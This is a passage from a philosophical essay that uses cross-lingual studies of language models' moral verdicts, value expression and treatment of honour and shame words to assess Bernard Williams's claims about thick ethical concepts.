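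Nine models completed all four combinations of English and Chinese. The researchers used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. Let Y(s, r) be the percentage of cases in which a model blames the narrator when the story is in language s and the reasoning in language r. The effect of the reasoning language is then

½ ( |Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)| )

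In each of the two differences, the story stays in one language and only the reasoning changes. The effect of the story language is the same calculation with the roles swapped. Averaged over the nine models, the effects were:

| Source of the dilemmas | Effect of story language | Effect of reasoning language |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Chinese collection | 3.3 points | 6.9 points |

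The reasoning language thus changed the percentage of blame verdicts about twice as much as the story language did. But that percentage shows only the net change, so it stays the same if ten verdicts switch to blame and ten switch away from it. When Li and colleagues counted individual switches, changing either language switched about as many verdicts for the Reddit dilemmas. For the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story language switched more verdicts in four of the nine models. It seems that changing the reasoning language pushes verdicts mostly in one direction, while translating the story moves them both ways. Most models were more lenient with everything in Chinese than with everything in English.

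The design helps with the question of competence because a model that merely misread Chinese should be unaffected by the reasoning language when the story stays in English. The effect of the reasoning language must therefore have another cause, though that cause could still be a weakness. The Chinese explanations were only about a quarter as long as the English ones, and shorter explanations tended to go with more lenient verdicts. The models may have reasoned less carefully in Chinese rather than applied more forgiving standards.

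Li and colleagues could control only the language of a model's written reasoning, and some Chinese models ignored the instruction to use English. Among the models that mostly complied, the reasoning language still had the larger effect on the Chinese dilemmas, by a factor of 1.6.

The researchers had five models rate how far each dilemma involved care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, then estimated how much each concern influenced the verdicts. The estimated order of importance stayed much the same in all four conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The verdicts differed mainly in overall severity, and were milder in Chinese.

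The six headings are a coarse test of description. The researchers found that "authority" behaved inconsistently until they divided it into authority within the family and the authority of institutions. This division improved their predictions. They based it on Confucian ethics, which has separate terms for filial piety (*xiao*) and institutional loyalty (*zhong*). The ranking of such headings can therefore stay stable while the thick concepts under them change a good deal.

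### Values in conversation and the morals of stories

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* examined 309,815 real conversations, spread evenly over three versions of Claude and 20 languages. Claude itself labelled each conversation for the presence of 339 values. The researchers looked for values that tend to occur together and found four main axes, one of which runs from warmth to rigour. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed.

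Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite and playful and praised people's ideas more often. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it challenged assumptions and corrected details. Anthropic points out that someone who asks about a business plan in Hindi could get a different impression of its quality from someone who asks about the same plan in Russian.

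This is good evidence that Claude's manner changes with the language in ordinary use. But the four axes account for only 15% of the variation in its values, and Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. Competence may play a part, since a model that knows less in Hindi can correct fewer details. The labels are also in English, and Claude may label as warmth what Hindi speakers consider normal courtesy.

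The study's main limitation for thick concepts is that it concerns how Claude treats people. It measures which values Claude's replies express, so it is relevant to evaluation in a broad sense, but it does not test what Claude would call honourable or whether Claude uses *izzat* as Urdu speakers do.

Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, came closer to thick concepts by asking what lesson a story teaches. A reader of Aesop's fable about the ant and the grasshopper may conclude that hard work pays off or that those who have plenty should share. Naming the lesson requires deciding which value the story is about, which involves both description and evaluation.

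Wu and Piper took summaries of 14 novels from 14 countries, used software to translate each one into all 14 languages, and collected three people's answers for every story in every language. Seven models answered as if they were native speakers from the same countries. Nearly all the models gave more similar answers across languages than people did. For one story, "justice" appeared in GPT-4o's answers in 12 of the 14 languages. Two small models varied more than people, but their answers were less like human ones, so Wu and Piper attribute the variation to poor quality.

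People who shared a language disagreed almost as much as people who didn't. The average similarity between answers was 0.42 for people with different languages and only 0.011 higher for people with the same language, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Most of the variety in the human answers therefore came from individuals, which weakens the case for seeing the better models' uniformity as a loss of cultural diversity. GPT-4o gave one answer per story in each language, and one person answering 14 times would also repeat themselves. To show that a model lacks cultural variety, one would have to collect several answers in each language and check whether they differ less than answers in different languages do.

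The human and model answers did differ in content. Wu and Piper had GPT-4o check each answer for the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security and benevolence. It found none of them in 36% of the human answers, compared with under 3% of the models' answers. One German reader of a Korean story wrote that fate takes strange paths, a remark that recommends little, if anything. The models mostly offered widely shared values and seldom mentioned power or pleasure. Honour is not among the ten values, so GPT-4o would have to classify a lesson about a family's honour under another value, such as tradition or security, or under none.

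Farid and colleagues found that models vary too much between languages, while Wu and Piper found that they vary too little. Both can be right, because a slightly harsher judgement can turn "permissible" into "impermissible" while the lesson a model draws from a story stays the same. Wu and Piper's conclusions are also based mainly on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whereas Farid and colleagues included several very small models that may make more mistakes.

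### Honour in Ottoman court registers

The test that deals most directly with honour uses historical texts. In *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers*, Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari (2026) tried to identify which of 54,670 Istanbul court records from 1513 to 1911 involved honour. They translated 25 items from a modern honour questionnaire into Ottoman Turkish, including one about having a family with a bad reputation, and added sentences with similar and opposite meanings. They scored each record for honour by taking its average cosine similarity to the items and similar sentences and subtracting its average similarity to the opposite ones.

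Three people trained in history or Turkish philology read 440 of the records. A majority judged that 31 involved honour and 404 did not, and the other five had no majority. The best embedding model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.80 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.89). The estimate is imprecise because so few records involved honour.

The researchers also asked language models directly whether honour was present, and scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on records with and without honour. A program that always answered "absent" would be right about 93% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. The best language model reached 0.68. Human readers also found the task hard. Their agreement was 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

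Mutaf and colleagues then read the records with the highest honour scores from one of their own models, which had an AUC of 0.65. Most were deeds that freed an enslaved person. The top ten records for individualism, which they measured in the same way, were all deeds of this kind too. The model may have been responding to the set phrases in these deeds. In a record with a somewhat lower score, which looks more like a matter of honour, neighbours complained about a group of people who drank wine, insulted soldiers and made improper remarks to Muslim families.

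The study tests the descriptive use of honour, because the models had to detect whether honour was at issue. A record that praised a family's honour and one that described its ruin would both count. The description of honour comes from a modern questionnaire. Mutaf and colleagues note that Ottoman speakers used the words *ırz* and *namus*, while modern Turkish also has *onur* (dignity) beside *namus* and *şeref*. They add that *ırz* acquired a more specifically gendered legal meaning in the nineteenth century. Because one score for all four centuries combines these concepts, they recommend a separate measure for each word and period.

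### What machine translation preserves

Many tests of moral judgement rely on translated material. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) examined how translation affects such material. He had Claude translate into Polish about 50,000 English Reddit and Twitter posts that people had already labelled for five moral themes: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. He then trained one program to predict the labels from the English posts and another to predict them from the Polish ones.

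The Polish versions worked almost as well. The AUC for care on the Reddit posts, for example, was 0.850 in English and 0.843 in Polish. Authority had the largest gap, with 0.801 in English and 0.785 in Polish. Skórski attributes this to differences in how Poles express authority, but English speakers wrote the posts, so a loss in translation seems at least as likely.

The result shows that a translation keeps enough descriptive content to identify a post's moral theme. It can't show that the evaluation stays the same, because the Polish posts kept their English labels and no Polish speakers relabelled them. Each label also covers both a virtue and its violation, so "loyalty" applies to praise of loyal friends and to complaints about traitors. In one post, Claude translated the neutral phrase "sleeping with her" with a much coarser Polish verb, which changes how the writer comes across but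 need not affect the label. Translating *hasham* as "shame" could likewise keep the theme but lose the praise.

### How a shared scale allows different verdicts

Experiments on the internal states of models suggest that many have a valence direction that works in several languages. This is compatible with the differences in their output between languages. Suppose a model's output blames someone whenever the valence score of their conduct falls below some threshold. The verdict could then differ between two languages because the score differs or because the threshold does.

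A model's threshold for blame might differ between languages. If the same act had a valence of −0.3 in both languages, a model with a threshold of −0.2 in English and −0.5 in Chinese would blame the person only in English. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that models kept their priorities but became more lenient.

Alternatively, the model might place the act at a different point on the scale because it describes the act differently in each language. For example, it might represent the young man who puts out his cigarette for his father as showing *hasham* in Arabic, with a valence of 0.5, and as being cowed in English, with a valence of −0.3. The verdicts would then differ even if the scale and the threshold were identical. This case is more interesting for thick concepts because the disagreement would come from how the model classified the act.

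Real models probably don't produce verdicts this simply, but researchers could test for the difference. They could give a model the same case in both languages, without honour or shame words, and measure its valence in the hidden states just before the verdict. If the valence matched but the verdicts differed, something like a threshold would explain the difference. If the valence already differed, they could ask the model to name the young man's behaviour in each language and see whether the names explained the gap. Native speakers would have to judge the same case, because otherwise a model that misunderstood the Arabic would look like one that had learned an Arabic concept.

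## What the findings show about Williams's claims

Williams wrote about human communities, so findings about language models bear on his claims only with further premises. Four tempting arguments connect the findings to his claims, but each has at least one weak premise.

### From shared valence to separability

Suppose researchers found exactly what the hypothesis predicts. Someone might then argue as follows:

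1. In a model, honour and shame words from different languages have similar valence, but the remainders of their vectors differ.
2. If a model can represent a thick word's valence apart from the rest of its meaning, the concept consists of an evaluation and an independent description.
3. Thick concepts are therefore separable.

Nobody has established the first premise for these words. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary emotion words and abstract nouns. *Hasham* and *lajja* name dispositions that people approve of, so they may well differ from "shame" in valence. But the argument would fail even if the premise were true, because any vector can be split along any direction. Subtracting a size direction from the vector for "elephant", for example, would not show that the concept of an elephant consists of bigness and an independent remainder.

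McDowell argues that someone who grasped only the neutral part of a thick concept would get its extension wrong in new cases. Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* describes the opposing view, that thick concepts have a "descriptive shape" people can master independently of the evaluation. The test is therefore whether the neutral part alone predicts how native speakers classify new cases.

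Researchers could write several hundred short scenes without honour or shame words, like the one in which a young man puts out his cigarette, and ask Awlad 'Ali speakers which of them show *hasham*. They could then train one program to predict the answers from a model's hidden states for the scenes, and another to predict them from the same hidden states with valence removed. Some test scenes should be of a kind not found in the training scenes, such as a video call with a father-in-law. Otherwise a program could succeed by matching surface details.

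If the second program did as well as the first, Hare's supporters would have evidence for a neutral description. McDowell's defenders could reply that a valence direction captures only general approval, whereas the point of *hasham*, the dignity of choosing to defer, is more specific. That point could still be present in the remainder, which would then not be neutral. They could add that the model learned from text by people who cared about such things, which is help that McDowell's outsider doesn't have.

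Hare's supporters might answer that the Awlad 'Ali's admiration for voluntary deference is a fact, which one can state without sharing the admiration. But a description that mentions what a community admires is closer to Elstein and Hurka's analysis than to Hare's. The two sides would then disagree about what counts as description, and the experiment could not settle that.

If the program did much worse without valence, this would count against Hare but not against Elstein and Hurka. The result could also vary from word to word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot argued that anything that causes offence by indicating a lack of respect is rude. If she was right, a neutral description is enough to determine when "rude" applies, but it is hard to think of an equally short one for *hasham*. Whatever the result, a finding about how vectors add would not by itself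 establish how the concepts should be analysed.

### From different descriptions to a way of life

This argument is meant to support Williams:

1. In a model, counterpart honour and shame words differ in descriptive content.
2. They differ because speakers of the two languages have different concepts.
3. The concepts differ because the communities live differently.
4. Each concept therefore belongs to a particular way of life.

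A difference in a model can have other causes, such as the subject matter of the training text. If "honour" appeared in English texts mostly in connection with medals and degrees, and *namus* appeared in Turkish texts mostly in court reports, the vectors would differ even if speakers applied the words to the same conduct. Rarity can also cause a difference, since models represent rare words less precisely. Researchers can reduce both problems by comparing words of similar frequency in texts about similar subjects.

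Words with several senses are harder to deal with. A fixed vector for *lajja* averages a boy's humiliation and a woman's modesty, so it will differ from the vector for "shame" even if one of the senses matches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar problem with "artist", which can apply to anyone who makes sculptures for a living or only to someone who lives up to what an artist should be. One view is that the word expresses a single concept with two dimensions, and another is that it expresses different concepts on different occasions. If the second view fits *lajja*, Bengali speakers may have the English concept of shame and several others under the same name.

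If a translator chose the wrong English word, a better one will remove the difference. But if no English word covers the same cases as the original term, calling every translation a mistranslation only restates what Williams's view predicts.

Even when speakers have different concepts, the reason need not be that they live differently. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) discusses an example from earlier experiments. In one story, someone who has never skied studies skiing from textbooks and videos. Asked whether this person knows how to ski, 68% of Japanese speakers but only 19% of English speakers said yes. In another, someone gains the ability to sing well by artificial means, without training. Asked whether this person knows how to sing well, 17% of Japanese speakers and 79% of English speakers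 said yes. Two professional translators had checked the wording.

Mizumoto and colleagues think the cause is linguistic. A cultural explanation would need one large influence making Japanese speakers more generous about skiing and another making them stricter about singing, and they know of neither. They also cite an analysis of the Japanese phrase as being more about how one ought to do something than whether one can. If they are right, two communities can apply corresponding words to different cases without valuing different things. The difference between "shame" and *vergüenza* over undiscovered thefts could be an example, since it may only reflect which situations each language's words for shame and guilt cover.

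Williams's conclusion requires evidence that a concept's boundaries follow a community's concerns. Pryor (2009), in *Thick concepts, reflection, and the loss of ethical knowledge*, explains why they might. A group has an interest in regulating how its members treat one another, so it singles out certain characteristics for praise or criticism. On this account, properly understanding the resulting concept requires knowing why the group chose those characteristics.

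This suggests a way to separate the effects of language from those of way of life. If Pryor is right, Arabic speakers who do not depend on patrons should use *hasham* differently from the Awlad 'Ali, if they use it at all. People who speak unrelated languages but live in similar hierarchies should have similar words. Fessler's work offers some support, because Indonesian *malu*, like *hasham*, can be a response to rank. A concept might then belong to a type of society found in several places. Williams could accept this, since he thought that fully separate cultures are at best rare.

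The best evidence that *hasham* belongs to a way of life still comes from fieldwork such as Abu-Lughod's, because a model's vectors can show that two words differ but not why.

### From correct use to the outside observer

If a model used *hasham* correctly, one might argue that it understands the concept from outside:

1. The model correctly predicts which new cases Awlad 'Ali speakers would call *hasham*.
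2. It does not share their values.
3. Anyone who can predict the use of a thick concept without sharing the values behind it is an outside observer in Williams's sense.
4. The model is therefore an outside observer of *hasham*.

Williams requires his observer to grasp a concept's evaluative point in imagination, as well as to predict how the concept is applied. If McDowell is right that nobody can get new cases right without grasping that point, then accurate prediction shows that the observer has grasped it. A model that succeeded with *hasham* would therefore either have grasped the concept's point or be a counterexample to McDowell's claim.

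McDowell's defenders can reply that a model is not a learner who has only a neutral description, because it has processed a vast number of sentences in which people praise and blame one another. It could rely on traces of other people's evaluations without grasping why anyone would care. That would explain success on ordinary cases, but it is less convincing for cases unlike anything in the training text.

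Predicting how people's judgements change with the circumstances would be better evidence that a model grasps the point of *hasham* than a high score on typical examples. Suppose two wives obey their husbands in the same way, but one has no male relatives to support her if she left. A model that understands *hasham* should predict that people will pity her and admire the other wife. It should also no longer predict that a family's women will show *hasham* in front of an old man once it is told that he is the family's client. Abu-Lughod's book describes both patterns, so a model could have learned them from there. Researchers would need new cases from living speakers, and would have to ask those speakers whether the model's reasons make sense.

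Mizumoto and colleagues argue that behaviour matters more here than internal representations because meaning is normative, in that speakers can decide they have been using a word wrongly and change how they use it. This suggests testing how a model responds to correction. A model that understood the word would extend a sound correction to similar cases and question an unsound one.

It also matters whether the model is speaking for itself. Williams's observer would not call anyone *mithashma* when speaking for himself. Moore adds that people who have lost a thick concept can still produce judgements with it while playing a role. A model might praise a woman's *hasham* in Arabic and call the same woman intimidated in English. If the model could explain that the Awlad 'Ali praise her for something that it would not praise itself, it would resemble Williams's observer. If it only switched judgements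 with the language, it would be more like an actor playing two parts, and it would be unclear whether it shared the community's values.

The only closely related evidence is about knowing how, which is not an ethical concept. In 2024, Mizumoto and colleagues gave four chatbots the skiing and singing stories and some variants, then pointed out conflicts between their English and Japanese answers. Microsoft's Copilot admitted that it had been inconsistent, but did not always correct itself in the same way. Google's Gemini sometimes defended both answers, as an outside observer might, though its reasons were inconsistent or missed the point. Current models are far more capable and may do better.

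### From the pull of English to lost knowledge

If models pull other languages towards English, they might seem to do what Williams feared from reflection:

1. Models shift the meanings of thick words in other languages towards those of English words.
2. People who rely on models will come to use these words as the models do.
3. A community that can no longer use a thick concept loses the ethical knowledge that involved it.
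4. Models can therefore destroy ethical knowledge in the way that Williams said reflection can.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed, and the clearest example comes from an old model. The second is plausible, but studies of what models write do not show how the people who use them come to speak. The third is Williams's own view. Even if all three are true, the conclusion treats two different processes as one.

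For Williams, reflection is something people do to their own practice. He contrasts it with the case of a tightrope walker who thinks about how she does it and then no longer can. Her thoughts give her no reason to stop, whereas people who reflect on a thick concept may conclude that they should live differently. On Pryor's account of how this can happen, people ask whether a concept is the right one to use, find that they can only answer yes by begging the question, and lose confidence in judgements that involve it. Williams thought that they also gain something, such as a better understanding of history and human nature.

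When a model moves the meaning of *lajja* towards "shame", it does so because of the proportions of its training text, not because anyone has asked whether a woman's modesty deserves praise or learned anything about history or human nature. The change is more like the spread of a translator's mistake.

Williams also said that modern societies may have drifted away from the concept of chastity without deliberately rejecting it, and a model might cause drift too. But on Moore's reading, the drift Williams described starts when people come to understand something that undermines the beliefs behind the concept. Moore also says that if reflection destroys ethical knowledge, people cannot recover it while the reflection continues. By contrast, knowledge lost through a model's averaging could return as soon as a grandmother explained *lajja* to her granddaughter, because the granddaughter would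 have no reason to doubt her.

The influence of English could therefore cause a loss of ethical knowledge, but that loss would not be an example of Williams's thesis. Models might also prompt reflection, for instance if a Bengali student read a chatbot's criticism of *lajja* and began to question the concept. In both cases people would stop using the word sincerely, so researchers would have to ask them why to tell the two apart.

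### The Cagliari Statement

In *Cagliari Statement on Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI* (October 2026), Çimendereli, Contesi and Mizumoto invited other philosophers to sign a protest against the influence of English. They had worked on the text with others at a conference in Cagliari that September. PhilEvents' *Interdisciplinary Perspectives on Linguistic Justice* lists the conference together with a workshop on linguistic justice.

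Weinberg (2026), in *Linguistic and Conceptual Justice in AI*, quotes the main passages of the Statement. Its signatories oppose "cross-linguistic deference", the tendency to settle disagreements between languages by treating the English judgement as correct. They hold that some of these disagreements are legitimate because words differ in meaning, and that removing them would make English the standard for everyone, though it is the native language of about 6% of the world's people. They want developers to align models separately for each language, using data on how ordinary speakers use their words. They also regard decisions about how models behave across languages as normative as well as technical.

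The chatbot experiment by Mizumoto and colleagues provides some relevant evidence. These were the answers to whether the person in each story knows how to ski or sing well:

| Story and language | Most speakers | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3 | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skiing, English | no | no | no | no | no |
| Skiing, Japanese | yes | no | no | yes | yes half the time |
| Singing, English | yes | no | no | yes | no |
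| Singing, Japanese | no | no | no | no | yes |

ChatGPT and Copilot ran on the same underlying model, yet only Copilot matched ordinary speakers in both languages. Mizumoto and colleagues suspect this reflects the two companies' policies, though they allow that it could be a by-product of training for other purposes. Either way, what developers do after the initial training makes a difference, as the Statement assumes.

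But the table is not good evidence that the models defer to English. ChatGPT and Claude gave the same answer in both languages, and in the singing story it was the answer that most Japanese speakers give. A model can be consistent across languages without following English speakers. These results come from 2024 chatbots, with only five or ten trials per question, so they are weak evidence about current models. Still, anyone who claims that a model defers to English needs to show it case by case.

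Mizumoto and colleagues concede that demanding consistency is not unreasonable, since a system that answers the same question differently in two languages can seem to contradict itself. But they argue that both answers can be correct if the words differ in meaning.

A commenter on the announcement, who identified itself as an AI agent, objected that if developers follow how ordinary speakers use their words, the majority in each language will override the minority and dialect uses that the Statement is meant to protect. Contesi replied that speakers differ in expertise, so ordinary usage need not mean what most people say, and that languages deserve more respect than one person's idiosyncrasies. This reply covers individual idiosyncrasies, but feminist criticism of *lajja* is not one, and it is unclear whether the feminists or their grandmothers are the experts on the word.

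Thick concepts make the proposal harder to carry out. Mizumoto and colleagues distinguish adapting a model to what words mean in a language from adapting it to a culture's values. The distinction works well for "know how", because a model can follow Japanese usage without approving of anything. But as Moore stresses, using a thick concept means taking on practical commitments. A model that used *namus* just as most Turkish speakers do would also praise and criticise women's conduct as they do. Developers could instead have the model explain the word from outside, as Williams's observer would, but then it would no longer use the word as ordinary speakers do.

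### Why Williams can accept a shared scale

If every language had a common scale from good to bad, Williams's account of thick concepts would be unaffected, because he never denied that cultures can share thin concepts. He thought that some vague ethical beliefs are universal, such as the belief that one needs a special reason to kill someone. He expected every ethical life to restrain killing, injury and lying, though in very different forms. He even allowed that the unreflective society he imagined might have rules expressed in something like "right" and "wrong".

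Williams denied that thin concepts are world-guided, so on his view Awlad 'Ali and English speakers could put the young man's silence at opposite ends of the same scale. It also would not count against his claims if some languages lacked a word for "right". Findings about valence in models are even less relevant to his claims, because a shared valence direction may only reflect what people find pleasant.

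A result about extension would be more damaging. If a program given only neutral descriptions of cases, and native speakers' answers about whether a thick word applied to them, could then classify unfamiliar kinds of cases as well as native speakers do, it would have found a neutral pattern with the same extension as the word. One such success would not refute Williams, who claimed only that we have no reason to assume that every thick concept has a neutral equivalent. He added that his argument hardly needs more than the possibility that some do not. But if the program succeeded with *hasham*, *lajja*, *namus* and most of the other words tested, it would be hard to keep believing that many thick concepts lack a neutral equivalent.

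Williams's claim that thick concepts belong to particular cultures would be weaker if people from very different societies sorted the same neutral cases in the same way with their words for honour and shame. The evidence on *hasham* and *vergüenza* already makes such agreement unlikely for some words.

Agreement among models would not show that Williams was wrong about objectivity, because he thinks objectivity depends on why people agree. Models learn from much the same text, so they could agree about right and wrong whether or not their judgments were true.
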